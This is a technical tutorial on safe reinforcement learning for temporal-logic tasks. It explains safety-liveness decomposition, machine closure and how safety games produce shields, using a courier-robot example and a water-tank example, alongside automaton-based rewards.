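# Combining safety shields with automaton-based rewards for temporal-logic tasks

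## Background: safety, liveness, shields and rewards from automata

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. After each action, the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward, and the agent gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Some tasks are easier to state as rules about behaviour over time than as numbers. For example, a delivery robot must never enter a hazardous area and must keep serving two rooms for as long as it runs. Temporal logic is a formal language for such rules. One way to train an agent on such a rule is to split the rule into two parts. A shield, which blocks or replaces actions, enforces the part about what must never happen. Rewards from an automaton, a small state machine that tracks progress on the task, encourage the agent to satisfy the part about what must keep happening.

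### Markov decision processes and the courier example

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions for each state, and a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action. Temporal logic also requires labels, so *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) labels each state with the set of basic statements that are true there. A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions that the MDP allows.

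A courier robot on one floor of a building makes a small example. It starts in room a.

| State | Label | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (room) | p | corridor | b |
| a (room) | p | shortcut | b with probability 0.9, x with probability 0.1 |
| b (room) | q | back | a |
| b (room) | q | door | c |
| b (room) | q | balcony | d |
| c (closet, no exit) | none | only one | c |
| d (ledge) | none | only one | x or b, with probability 0.5 each |
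| x (hazard, no exit) | x | only one | x |

The specification is that the courier must never enter x and must visit both p and q infinitely often. This means that after any point in time, it visits each of p and q again.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may depend on the whole history and may randomise; a stationary policy depends only on the current state. Suppose the courier always takes the shortcut from a and always goes back from b. It survives ten trips from a with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35, and survives forever with probability 0. If it always takes the corridor from a instead, it meets the specification with probability 1. If it takes the shortcut once and the corridor after that, it succeeds with probability 0.9, but this policy needs memory because it acts differently in a on the first visit than on later ones.

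Reinforcement learning usually scores a policy by its expected discounted return, which is the expected sum of rewards after the reward at step t is multiplied by γᵗ, for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent maximises this return. Memory does not help with this objective, since an optimal stationary policy always exists, as Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) note in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*. For a temporal-logic specification, the objective is instead the probability that the whole infinite run satisfies the specification. Bozkurt (2024), in *Toward Assured Autonomy with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, states the task as finding a policy that maximises this probability over all policies. Most of the techniques below convert this objective into one of maximising expected discounted return.

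### Linear temporal logic, safety and liveness

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from labels with "and", "or", "not" and a few operators about time. G φ means that φ holds always, at every step from now on. F φ means that φ holds eventually, at some step. The formula ψ U φ, "ψ until φ", means that φ holds at some step and ψ holds at every step before it, and X φ means that φ holds at the next step. Operators nest. GF p, "always eventually p", says that at every point of the run a visit to p still lies ahead, which is the same as visiting p infinitely often. FG p is stronger: from some point on, p holds without a break. The courier's specification is

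G ¬x ∧ GF p ∧ GF q.

A formula is a safety formula if every sequence of labels that violates it has a bad prefix, which is a finite beginning whose every continuation also violates the formula (*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). G ¬x is the simplest kind, since the prefix becomes bad when the courier enters x. Safety formulas can also require memory of earlier steps, as in the rule that a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, 2017).

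Liveness is the opposite case: no finite history can violate the formula, because every finite history has some continuation that satisfies it. Alechina and Logan point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields* that F φ has no bad prefix, and the same is true of GF p. This definition depends only on sequences of labels, not on the floor plan. A courier that has sat in the closet for a million steps has still not violated GF p in the logical sense, because some sequence of labels continues its history and satisfies the formula, even though the closet has no exit in the MDP. This gap between what the logic allows and what the environment allows matters a great deal for shields, because any LTL specification splits into a safety part and a liveness part, and a safety shield uses only the safety part.

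### Automata, the product MDP and end components

A learner that looks only at the current room cannot tell whether p or q is due next. An automaton on infinite words provides the missing memory by reading the labels of the run one by one and changing state after each. Under the Büchi condition, the automaton accepts the run if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often.

A three-state automaton is enough for GF p ∧ GF q. In state 0, p is due, and reading p moves the automaton to state 1, where q is due. Reading q there moves it to state 2, the accepting state, which marks a finished round. From state 2, the automaton moves to state 1 if the next label is p and to state 0 otherwise. In states 0 and 1, any other label leaves the state unchanged.

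This automaton is deterministic, with one possible move for each label. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every LTL formula; FG p is a standard example. The reward schemes of Hahn and colleagues and of Bozkurt therefore use limit-deterministic Büchi automata (LDBAs), which can make nondeterministic choices only before they enter the component that holds the accepting states. For FG p, the choice is a guess that p will hold forever from now on. Bozkurt's construction makes this guess an extra action for the agent.

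Each state of the product MDP pairs an environment state with an automaton state, and each step updates both. If the automaton reads the label of the room the courier is leaving, the courier starts at (a, 0), takes the corridor to (b, 1) and goes back to (a, 2). While it keeps to the corridor, it then alternates between (b, 1) and (a, 2), visiting the accepting automaton state every second step. If it opens the door instead, it goes from (b, 1) to (c, 2) and then to (c, 0), where it stays. A stationary policy in the product MDP can do what would require memory in the original MDP.

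An end component is a set of states, with a choice of actions in each, such that the agent can stay inside forever and can reach each state from every other. In the courier's product, the states (b, 1) and (a, 2) form an end component with the actions "back" and "corridor". With "shortcut" added they would not, since that action can take the agent out of the set to x. The closet state (c, 0) is an end component by itself. Hahn and colleagues recall a classical theorem that under any policy the run settles in some end component with probability 1, and that once inside one the agent can stay there and try all its state-action pairs with probability 1. So the greatest achievable probability of satisfying a Büchi condition is the greatest probability of reaching an end component that contains an accepting state and staying in it. This probability is 1 for the courier at a and 0.5 from the ledge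 d.

### Q-learning and its convergence conditions

With a known MDP, one could find these components and compute the best policy directly. A learning agent does not know the probabilities. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, does without them. It keeps a table of estimates Q(s, u), one for each state s and action u, of the discounted return from taking u in s and acting optimally afterwards. After each trial of u in s, with reward R and next state s′, it updates one entry:

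Q(s, u) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, u) + α · (R + γ · max Q(s′, u′)),

where the maximum runs over the actions u′ available in s′, and the step size α sets how far the new sample moves the old estimate.

For a finite MDP with bounded rewards and γ below 1, the table converges to the true optimal values with probability 1 under conditions on the step sizes and on the choice of samples. Regehr and Ayoub (2021) collect these conditions in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*. For every state-action pair (s, u), the step sizes used when the agent tries that pair must add up to infinity, while their squares must have a finite sum. The first requirement lets the estimate move any distance from a bad starting value, and the second makes the noise die away. A step size of 1/n at the n-th trial of a pair meets both requirements, but a constant 0.1 fails the second and 1/n² fails the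 first. Since no step size exceeds 1, the sum can be infinite only if the agent tries every state-action pair infinitely often.

*A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) notes that the learner can visit the state-action pairs in any order, as long as it tries each one infinitely often. The courier needs this freedom because an unbroken run that enters c or x never leaves, and so cannot try every pair infinitely often. Training therefore has to use episodes that return the courier to a. Regehr and Ayoub's proof allows this because it specifies how each trial produces the next state but lets the following trial begin anywhere. Belomestny and colleagues prove convergence for a learner that can sample any pair at will, an assumption they call unrealistic in practice.

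The exploration condition is a problem for a safety specification. Q-learning's guarantee requires the courier to try every action infinitely often, including "shortcut". Each try of "shortcut" lands in x with probability 0.1, so a thousand tries lead to about a hundred falls.

### Shields and automaton-based rewards

A shield removes this problem by restricting what the agent may try. Alshiekh and colleagues synthesize the shield before training, using the safety part of the specification and a coarse model of the environment. A pre-shield then offers the agent only allowed actions at each step, while a post-shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action if it is forbidden. In the courier example, the shield blocks both "shortcut" and "balcony". The ledge is not itself a hazard, but its only action may lead to x, so the shield must act one step earlier. Without those two actions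 the courier is surely safe, meaning that no possible run reaches x, whatever the probabilities are. This guarantee depends on the model, so if the floor plan omits a hazard, the shield does not protect against it.

An automaton-based scheme rewards the agent for progress that the automaton records, typically when it passes through an accepting state. Alechina and Logan point out that reward machines and shields are both finite automata that read events, but a reward machine outputs rewards and a shield outputs sets of safe actions. Rewards are hard to choose because the specification requires only that accepting visits continue forever, while a sum of rewards also depends on how frequent they are. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that surely reaches an accepting transition every ten steps with one that with probability 0.5 reaches one at every step and otherwise never does. The first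 is better for the specification, but at one unit of reward per acceptance it averages 0.1 per step, against 0.5 for the second. Sound schemes choose rewards and discounting together, so that expected return approaches the probability of satisfaction in a limit.

The main reason to use a shield as well as a reward is that a reward can only discourage violations, and an agent without a shield typically learns that an action is bad by taking it. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) trained a delivery drone in a grid world where a second drone tried to collide with it. The reward penalised collisions. Their results, which Alechina and Logan reproduce, show that the unshielded drone eventually learned to avoid collisions and earn about as much reward as the shielded drone, but committed violations while learning. The shielded drone committed none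 and learned in a fraction of the time. Raising the penalty does not obviously solve the problem. In a 9×9 grid world, Alshiekh and colleagues gave one unshielded agent large penalties for unsafe actions, but it still incurred negative rewards and never reached the shielded agent's top score. These environments are small, and the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown, but the need to sample bad actions comes from the learning method itself.

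The final policy can also be unsafe, which matters even if accidents during training do not. Here the liveness reward alone would eventually teach the courier to take the corridor, because x has no exit and a courier that falls into it stops visiting p and q. This does not hold in every environment. Bozkurt warns that maximising the probability of a single combined formula can produce a policy whose chance of staying safe is much lower than it could have been. Suppose one policy satisfies the whole formula with probability 0.6 and hits the hazard otherwise, while another is always safe and completes the task with probability 0.5. Maximising the probability of the whole formula selects the first policy. Bozkurt therefore gives safety strict priority over the rest of the task, and a shield goes further by removing the unsafe choice.

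A safety shield does not make the agent carry out its task. It allows "door", and a courier that stays in the closet forever is safe. The automaton-based reward provides the incentive to keep moving between a and b.

### Converging to what?

Q-learning's convergence theorem requires the agent to try every state-action pair, but when a shield is combined with automaton-based rewards, the agent cannot try the pairs the shield blocks. If the theorem still applies, it applies to the shielded MDP, in which the blocked actions do not exist. "Optimal" then means optimal among policies that use only the allowed actions.

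Let Π be the set of all policies and Π_S the subset that use only actions the shield allows. A surely safe shield makes every policy in Π_S satisfy the safety part, so within Π_S the probability of satisfying the whole specification equals the probability of satisfying the liveness part. The highest probability of satisfying the whole specification within Π_S is at most the highest within Π. For the courier at a the two are equal, because the shield allows both "corridor" and "back" and both succeed with probability 1, but nothing so far establishes that they are equal in general. The learner also seeks the policy with the highest discounted return, which may differ from the policy with the highest probability of satisfaction. The central question is therefore whether a shielded learner with automaton-based rewards converges to a policy that maximises the probability of satisfying the liveness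 part, and whether that maximum is over Π_S or over Π.

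## Splitting the specification into a safety part and a liveness part

The set Π_S of policies that a shield allows depends on which part of the specification the shield enforces as the safety part. The split seems obvious for the courier because its specification G ¬x ∧ GF p ∧ GF q is already a conjunction, with G ¬x for the shield and GF p ∧ GF q for the rewards. Other formulas mix safety and liveness under a single operator. Even when a formula is a conjunction, a split can look correct but leave part of the safety requirement out of the shield's half.

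### The decomposition theorem

A property is a set of infinite sequences, such as all the label sequences that satisfy a given LTL formula. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their safety property is the closure of P, the smallest safety property that contains P. A sequence belongs to the closure if every finite prefix of it can be extended to a sequence that satisfies P. The closure therefore excludes only sequences that have a bad prefix for P.

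The liveness property L consists of all sequences that satisfy P, together with all sequences outside the closure. A sequence in both L and the closure must satisfy P, so their intersection is P. L is a liveness property because every finite history has a continuation in L. If some continuation of the history satisfies P, that continuation is in L. If none does, the history is a bad prefix, so all its continuations lie outside the closure and are therefore in L.

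For the courier, the closure is G ¬x, because any history that has avoided x can continue by alternating p and q forever. The theorem's liveness part is (GF p ∧ GF q) ∨ F x, meaning that the courier either keeps serving both rooms or enters the hazard at some point. The liveness part is not unique, since the simpler formula GF p ∧ GF q has the same intersection with G ¬x. The theorem gives the largest one.

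The shield needs the closure itself, and not just any pair of formulas with the right conjunction. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, as long as there are at least two different states. If no state carries both p and q, for example, G ¬x is equivalent to

(G ¬x ∨ FG p) ∧ (G ¬x ∨ FG q).

No finite history violates either half, because the logic allows even a courier in the hazard to move on and see p forever or q forever. Splitting the specification this way would therefore leave the shield with nothing to enforce.

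### Computing the split from an automaton

The split that the theorem guarantees can be computed when a Büchi automaton describes the property. In Alpern and Schneider's *Recognizing safety and liveness* (1987), an automaton can reject either by visiting accepting states only finitely often or by reading a label for which it has no transition. Their construction separates these two causes. The procedure below is their construction with the extra step that a shield needs.

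1. Delete every state from which the automaton accepts no sequence. These are the states with no path to an accepting state that lies on a cycle.
2. Make all remaining states accepting. The automaton can now reject only through a missing transition, and it accepts exactly the closure.
3. If the result is nondeterministic, apply the subset construction. Each new state is the set of old states that the automaton could be in after the labels read so far.
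4. To get the liveness part from a deterministic automaton, return to the result of step 1 and direct every missing transition to a new accepting state with no way out.

For a nondeterministic automaton, step 4 needs more work: the liveness automaton must accept whatever the original accepts and also whatever the closure rejects.

Step 3 matters because the shield must check after each label whether the history is still good. The subset construction works after step 2 because acceptance then requires only that some run of the automaton continues, so the history becomes bad when the set of possible states becomes empty. The construction does not work for Büchi automata in general, and Alpern and Schneider show that it fails on FG p. The resulting automaton can also be much larger, since an automaton with 10 states has 1,023 non-empty subsets.

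The courier's three-state automaton describes the whole specification once its transitions on x are removed. Every state can still reach the accepting state 2, so step 1 deletes nothing. After step 2, the three states behave identically because each rejects x and accepts everything else. They merge, so the automaton for the courier's shield has a single state.

The same construction can test whether an automaton describes a safety or a liveness property. It describes a safety property if step 2 does not change the set of sequences accepted after step 1, and a liveness property if the automaton from step 2 accepts every sequence. For a deterministic automaton, the liveness condition means that no transitions are missing after step 1.

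### Until, response and deadlines

Three common patterns show where the line between safety and liveness falls.

| Specification | Safety part | Liveness part | States in the shield's automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed U arrived | closed W arrived | F arrived | 2 |
| G(request → F grant) | none | the whole formula | 1 |
| every request gets a grant within k steps | the whole formula | none | k + 1 |

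The until formula requires the courier to keep its lid closed until it arrives. Its automaton has a waiting state and an accepting state for "arrived". The waiting state has no transition for an open lid before arrival. Step 2 makes the waiting state accepting too, so the automaton also accepts runs in which the courier keeps its lid closed forever and never arrives. The result is the weak until, W, which drops the requirement that the awaited event occur. F arrived restores that requirement. Alpern and Schneider mention that Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck had classed "until" as liveness, and they object that an event which comes too early is a "bad thing". The classification matters here because if a designer left the whole until formula to the reward, the shield would let the courier open its lid on the way.

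The response formula, "every request is eventually granted", is a pure liveness property. However many requests are pending, the history can continue with a grant and no further requests, so a shield for this formula would never block an action.

Adding a deadline of k steps turns the same requirement into a pure safety property, because a violation can be detected exactly k steps after the unanswered request. The automaton needs one state for "nothing pending" and one for each number of steps, from 0 to k − 1, that the oldest pending request has waited. It can ignore newer requests because one grant answers all pending requests. The shield computation works on pairs of environment and automaton states, so a 100-step deadline in an environment with 10,000 states raises the number of pairs from 10,000 to 1,010,000. Three kinds of request with separate 100-step deadlines need 101³ automaton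 states, slightly over a million.

A designer can avoid this growth by dropping the deadline and leaving "eventually" to the reward, but this weakens the specification, since a policy that answers each request after a million steps satisfies the response formula. A deadline, however, can be impossible to guarantee. Suppose each attempt to grant a request succeeds with probability 0.9. Repeated attempts eventually succeed with probability 1, but the first n attempts all fail with probability 0.1ⁿ. No policy can then meet any finite deadline surely, so once a request arrives, a surely safe shield has no action it can allow.

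### Hand-written splits and machine closure

Suppose a hospital robot must visit a contaminated ward, with label p, and a sterile ward, with label q, but must never enter the sterile ward after the contaminated one. A designer might write

S = G(p → G ¬q) and L = F p ∧ F q.

The intended task is S ∧ L, where S is a safety formula and L is a liveness formula. But a shield that enforces only S allows the robot to enter the contaminated ward (p) first. The shield must then block the sterile ward (q), which makes L impossible to satisfy. The closure of S ∧ L also requires ¬p W q, which forbids any visit to the contaminated ward before the first visit to the sterile ward.

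The automaton procedure finds this requirement. An automaton for S ∧ L needs four states: neither ward visited, only q visited, only p visited, and q then p visited, which is the accepting state. The "only p visited" state has no transition on q, so it has no path to the accepting state. Step 1 deletes it, along with the transition on p from the initial state. The resulting shield blocks the contaminated ward until the robot has visited the sterile one.

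Checking the formula's syntax would not catch the mistake. *Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers* (Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic, 2021) recalls that an LTL formula is a safety formula if negation applies only to single labels and the only temporal operators are X and G. S passes this check once p → G ¬q is rewritten as ¬p ∨ G ¬q. This confirms that S belongs in the shield, but doesn't show whether S includes everything that belongs there.

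The right test is machine closure. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, call a specification machine closed if its safety part S equals the closure of S ∧ L. This means that every finite history S allows must have a continuation that satisfies both S and L. The hospital specification fails this test because S allows a history that begins with p. Apt, Francez and Katz (1988), in *Appraising Fairness in Languages for Distributed Programming*, had used essentially the same condition under the name "feasibility". They were concerned that a scheduler could reach a state from which no fair continuation exists. Lamport notes in *Fairness and Hyperfairness* that they stated the condition for a whole programming language rather than a single specification.

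A split can fail this test completely. In a reply on the mailing list for the specification language TLA+, Leslie Lamport gives the example of a number x that starts at 1 or 2 and can change only by doubling, with the liveness requirement that x eventually equals 17. No history that the safety part allows can be extended to meet this requirement. Lamport was answering a contributor who had asked, in *Safety Liveness Decomposition and Machine Closure*, whether a pair that fails the test can be repaired by decomposing its conjunction again. It can, because the new safety part is by definition the closure of the conjunction, which makes the new pair machine closed.

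Dederichs and Weber argued in 1990 that designers should always write machine-closed specifications. In *Preserving Liveness* (1991), Abadi, Alpern and colleagues agreed that most reasonable specifications will have this form, but they rejected it as a rule because some high-level specifications are simpler without it and routine proof steps can destroy it. The hospital task supports their view, since S and L state the two requirements more plainly than the closure does. For shielding, it is sensible to let the designer write the readable pair and have a program compute the closure of the whole conjunction. The usual tools already do much of this work. A developer of Spot, a software library for automata on infinite words, writes in the issue *partition an automaton into safety and liveness* that the library uses the safety closure to build monitors.

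A learner with the weaker shield for S should still find that visiting the sterile ward first is best if it maximises the probability of L. But it has to learn this by failing, and in each failed episode the robot permanently violates the specification while the shield detects no violation.

### Dead ends in a particular environment

The courier's split is machine closed, because any sequence of labels without x can be continued in a way that keeps visiting both p and q forever. But the closure is defined over all label sequences, including those that the floor plan cannot produce, so it does not rule out entering the closet. The closet is a dead end, meaning a safe state from which the agent can no longer satisfy the liveness part.

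Checking machine closure does detect the closet if the safety property includes the floor plan. Let E be the set of runs the floor plan allows. Abadi and Lamport show that the behaviours of a state machine always form a safety property, so "the run is in E and avoids x" is also a safety property. The history a, b, c satisfies it, but no continuation in E returns to p, so the combined pair is not machine closed. The post *Machine Closure* (2020) describes the same situation in general terms, with a path that takes only safe steps but gets stuck in a region of dead ends.

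For an MDP, even this version of the test is too lenient, because it checks only that a good continuation exists, not how likely it is. Suppose a landing has both labels p and q, and its only action keeps the courier there with probability 0.9 and otherwise drops it into the closet. The run that stays on the landing forever satisfies the liveness part, so the landing passes the test. But the probability of staying for n steps is 0.9ⁿ, which tends to 0, so the courier ends up in the closet with probability 1. Finding every dead end in an MDP requires checking whether some policy satisfies the liveness part with positive probability, which depends on the end components. A shield that also blocked "door" would remove the courier's dead end, but building it requires knowing that the closet has no exit.

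### What the reward automaton should track

With the shield in place, the reward automaton can track either the liveness part alone or the whole specification. If the shield works, every run it allows satisfies the safety part, so such a run satisfies the whole specification exactly when it satisfies the liveness part. The choice therefore does not change which policies have the highest probability of satisfying the task.

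Splitting the specification can change the size of the problem. Bozkurt and colleagues give the safety formula and the remaining task separate automata, and each state of their product MDP combines an environment state with a state of each automaton. They use no shield, but a shielded learner needs the same three components because the allowed actions can depend on the state of the safety automaton. Suppose the courier also has to answer requests within 100 steps. The safety automaton then has 101 states and the automaton for GF p ∧ GF q has 3, which makes 303 combinations for each environment state. A reward automaton for the whole specification also has 303 states, and a table that pairs it with the shield's automaton has 30,603 entries per environment state and action. Only 303 of these can occur, since both automata track the same waiting time. The duplication wastes memory if the learner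 allocates the full table in advance, but has almost no effect if the learner creates entries only as they occur.

Some reward schemes accept only specifications without a safety part. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent over a single lifetime without resets. They accept only absolute liveness specifications, meaning that a satisfying sequence still satisfies the specification after any finite history is put in front of it. GF p ∧ GF q qualifies, but the courier's whole specification does not, because the added history could contain x. Splitting off the safety part therefore leaves a formula that the scheme can handle. The floor plan is still unsuitable, because Kazemi and colleagues also assume that the agent can get from every state to every other, and the closet breaks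 that assumption. The response formula is liveness but not absolute liveness, because a sequence with no requests and no grants satisfies it but fails once an unanswered request is put in front.

The choice matters most when the shield's model is wrong. Suppose the hazard x is a wet patch of floor that the model omits and that the courier can enter and leave. With a reward automaton for the whole specification, the courier earns nothing more after entering x. With one for GF p ∧ GF q, it still earns rewards for visiting the two rooms. The liveness automaton that step 4 produces is worse than either, because entering x takes it to an accepting state that it never leaves. If each accepting visit earns a reward, the courier then earns one at every step. A designer who takes the liveness part straight from the procedure should replace it with the simpler formula before computing rewards, or use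 the whole specification if the model is in doubt.

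## Building the shield from the safety part

A program can compute the shield from the deterministic automaton for the safety part and a model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues treat the environment as an opponent in a game. The agent picks an action, the opponent picks any outcome the model allows, and the agent loses if the safety automaton ever rejects. The shield allows an action if the agent can still avoid losing afterwards, whatever the opponent does.

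### The safety game

The construction has four steps.

1. Add an error state to the safety automaton and direct every missing transition to it. All other states count as safe.
2. Form the product of this automaton with the environment model. Let W₀ be the set of product states in which the automaton is not in its error state.
3. Compute W₁, W₂ and so on. A state of Wᵢ stays in Wᵢ₊₁ if at least one of its actions has all its possible successors in Wᵢ. Stop when a round removes nothing. The remaining set W is the winning region.
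4. In each state of W, allow exactly the actions whose possible successors all lie in W.

The courier's safety automaton has a single safe state, so the product has the same states as the floor plan and W₀ = {a, b, c, d}. The first round removes the ledge d because its only action may lead to x. Room a stays because of "corridor", b stays because of "back", and the closet c stays because its only action leads back to c. The second round removes nothing, so W = {a, b, c}. The shield therefore blocks "balcony" in b because it leads to d, and "shortcut" in a because it may lead to x. It still allows "door", which leads to c.

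The automaton matters more when the rule depends on what happened earlier. Alshiekh and colleagues use a 100-litre hot-water tank as their running example. The inflow is 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and the outflow is always between 0 and 1 litre per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The safety automaton has six safe states, which record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one second, two seconds or longer. Combining these six states with 100 water levels and adding two special states gives a game with 602 states.

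The solution forbids opening the valve above level 93, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second could add 6 litres, enough to fill the tank from level 94. It also forbids closing the valve at level 3, because three seconds of outflow could empty the tank. The designer does not have to work out these limits, because they follow from the fixed point.

Each round extends the search one step further back from the hazard. If each round removes only one state, rescanning the whole game every time takes quadratic time. Könighofer and colleagues describe a faster version that works backwards from the unsafe states in time linear in the size of the graph. The size of the automaton can be a bigger obstacle. Alechina and Logan note that it can be doubly exponential in the length of the safety formula, although the tank's fairly long formula needs only six safe states.

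### Why the shield is non-blocking and most permissive

A shield must never leave the agent without an action. Every state in W has at least one allowed action, since otherwise another round would have removed it. Every allowed action keeps the agent in W. So an agent that starts in W always has an allowed action and never reaches the error state, whichever allowed actions it picks.

The shield is also the most permissive one, because from any state that the algorithm removed in round i, some possible run reaches the error state within i steps, whatever the agent does. This follows by induction, since every action in that state has a possible successor that was unsafe from the start or that the algorithm removed in an earlier round, and from that successor the error state is at most i − 1 steps away.

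A surely safe policy never chooses a blocked action, because a blocked action has a possible successor outside W, from which no policy can rule out a violation. The shield therefore never interferes with a surely safe policy. Π_S, the set of policies that use only allowed actions, is exactly the set of surely safe policies, apart from choices after histories that cannot occur. If the starting state lies outside W, that set is empty and no surely safe shield exists.

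In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) define a shield as having strong safety if it turns every policy into a safe one, and strong permissiveness if it leaves every safe policy unchanged. They credit Alshiekh and colleagues with the result that the classical shield has both properties when the tolerated probability of a violation is zero. Shields that tolerate some risk cannot in general have both.

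### Why the probabilities do not matter

The construction uses only the set of possible successors of each action, not their probabilities. "Shortcut" leads to x with probability 0.1, but the shield would still block it if the probability were one in a million. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) explains this by treating the probabilities as one strategy that the opponent might follow. In its version of the water tank, an open valve lets in 1 or 2 litres and the outflow is 0 or 1, with probability 0.25 for each combination. The shield has to work against every strategy of the opponent, so it stays the same if these probabilities change.

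The designer therefore needs to know which transitions can happen, but not how often. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) explicitly assumes that the agent has a partial model with exactly the right transition graph and unknown but positive probabilities.

In a finite MDP, requiring safety with probability 1 allows the same policies as requiring it on every possible run, so it does not make the shield less strict. Every surely safe policy is also safe with probability 1. If a policy is not surely safe, some possible run violates the safety part within finitely many steps. The probability of those steps is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive, and the policy is not safe with probability 1 either.

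The argument depends on the violation being visible after finitely many steps, so it does not apply to liveness. For example, repeated attempts to grant a request can succeed with probability 1 even though some possible infinite run never grants it.

Because the construction ignores probabilities, it treats a very unlikely accident the same as a likely one. Suppose "corridor" also led to x once in a million trips. Room a would then no longer be in the winning region, and the courier would have no shield. This is correct if the courier runs forever, since it would eventually fall with probability 1. But if it makes only 1,000 corridor trips, the chance of an accident is about 0.001, which a designer might well accept.

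### Pre-shields and post-shields

The same winning region gives both kinds of shield, and Heck and colleagues show how to convert one into the other. The pre-shield derived from a post-shield offers exactly the actions that the post-shield would leave unchanged. Converting a pre-shield into a post-shield requires a rule for choosing a substitute for a blocked action.

A pre-shield leaves the final choice to the learner, but the learning algorithm must accept a changing list of actions. Könighofer and colleagues point out that versions of proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning, two common neural-network algorithms, can do this. A post-shield needs no such support and can protect an agent whose policy is already fixed. It must stay in place after training because the trained agent may still propose blocked actions. The two kinds of shield also differ in how the agent should update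 its estimates after the shield substitutes an action, which affects convergence.

The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues replaces an unsafe action with an arbitrary but fixed allowed action. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proves that the substitutes can come from any deterministic winning strategy of the game and the post-shield will still interfere only when necessary. "Back" and "door" are therefore equally safe substitutes for "balcony", but they differ greatly for the courier's task, because substituting "door" puts the courier in the closet permanently. As a partial remedy, Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of actions. The shield executes the first safe one and picks its own substitute only if every action on the list is unsafe.

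### When the model is too coarse or wrong

The game does not need the full MDP. Alshiekh and colleagues use an abstraction, an automaton that reads actions and coarse observations and must accept every sequence the real environment can produce. The abstraction can leave out whatever is irrelevant to safety. For a delivery drone, Könighofer and colleagues suggest dropping the temperature and the goal's location. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same workflow for the software tool TempestPy, where the designer keeps only the safety-relevant features and, for a worst-case guarantee, replaces the probabilities with an adversary's choices.

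If an abstraction allows more transitions than the real environment does, the shield remains safe but can block harmless actions. Suppose the abstraction does not clearly distinguish room b from the ledge, so it lists both as possible results of "corridor". The first round removes d as before. The second now removes a, because "corridor" might lead to d and "shortcut" might lead to x. The winning region shrinks to {b, c}, and a courier that starts in a has no shield. Even if it started in b, its only allowed action would be "door".

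"Most permissive" is therefore relative to the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes least among all shields that are safe in every MDP the abstraction covers. For any action the shield blocks, they construct an MDP that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, and that gives every transition in the abstraction a positive probability. In that MDP, taking the blocked action would risk a violation whatever the agent did next.

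An abstraction that omits a real transition is worse, because the guarantee then fails. If the floor plan shows the ledge leading only to b, d stays in the winning region, the shield allows "balcony", and half of the courier's steps from the ledge end in the hazard. Könighofer and colleagues also note that a shield cannot make a vision system classify objects correctly, so the guarantee also assumes correct labels.

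Sometimes the agent observes something that the model rules out. Alshiekh and colleagues treat this as a win for the agent and merge all such cases into a "paradise state", one of the two special states in the water-tank game. This makes the game solvable, because the opponent can choose any observation, including impossible ones. If those counted as losses for the agent, the opponent could win immediately from every state.

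At runtime, however, the convention can make the shield stop blocking unsafe actions, and Alechina and Logan call it a "debatable choice". For example, the model might omit the harmless possibility that "corridor" occasionally leaves the courier in a. The first time the courier stays there after "corridor", the game moves to the paradise state, where every action counts as winning, and the shield allows "shortcut" from then on. A safer implementation would look up the courier's actual room in the winning region and keep blocking the same actions. If the agent is already outside the winning region, Könighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback such as braking, landing or taking the least risky action available.

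### The original experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on several small environments. The 2017 preprint includes the Atari game Seaquest, which the 2018 conference version replaces with a maze similar to Pac-Man.

| Environment | Learner | Time to build the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid with walls and bombs | Q-learning with a table | 2 s | Only unshielded agents earned negative rewards |
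| 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | Q-learning with a table | 0.6 s | Only one shielded setting found the optimal path |
| Car driving around a block, 480×480 pixels | Deep Q-network | 2 s | The shielded car never crashed; the unshielded car was still crashing at the end |
| Seaquest | Deep Q-network | Not reported | Same performance, with no violations under the shield |
| Water tank | Q-learning and SARSA, a close relative | Under 1 s | All agents found an optimal policy, the shielded ones much sooner |
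| Pac-Man-like maze, 18×5 | Approximate Q-learning | Under 7 s | The shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode |

In the 15×9 grid, the successful setting used a post-shield, let the agent submit three ranked actions, and gave no penalty when the shield blocked a proposed action. The shield also kept agents safe when they submitted a single action or received penalties, but those agents settled on longer paths.

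An abstraction can be very coarse. For the car, the shield used only which sides were within 60 pixels of a wall, while the learner received the car's position and heading. In Seaquest, the learner received only the screen image, but the shield read the submarine's depth, its oxygen level and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. A physical robot would have to estimate such quantities with its sensors.

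These results support the claim that shields for small safety problems take little computation to build and often speed up learning. They are weaker evidence about shields built from imperfect models, because both grid-world shields used an exact description of the environment. The rewards were hand-written, such as a single reward for visiting all the marked regions in order, so the experiments did not test a shield together with rewards computed from a liveness automaton.

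## Turning the liveness part into rewards

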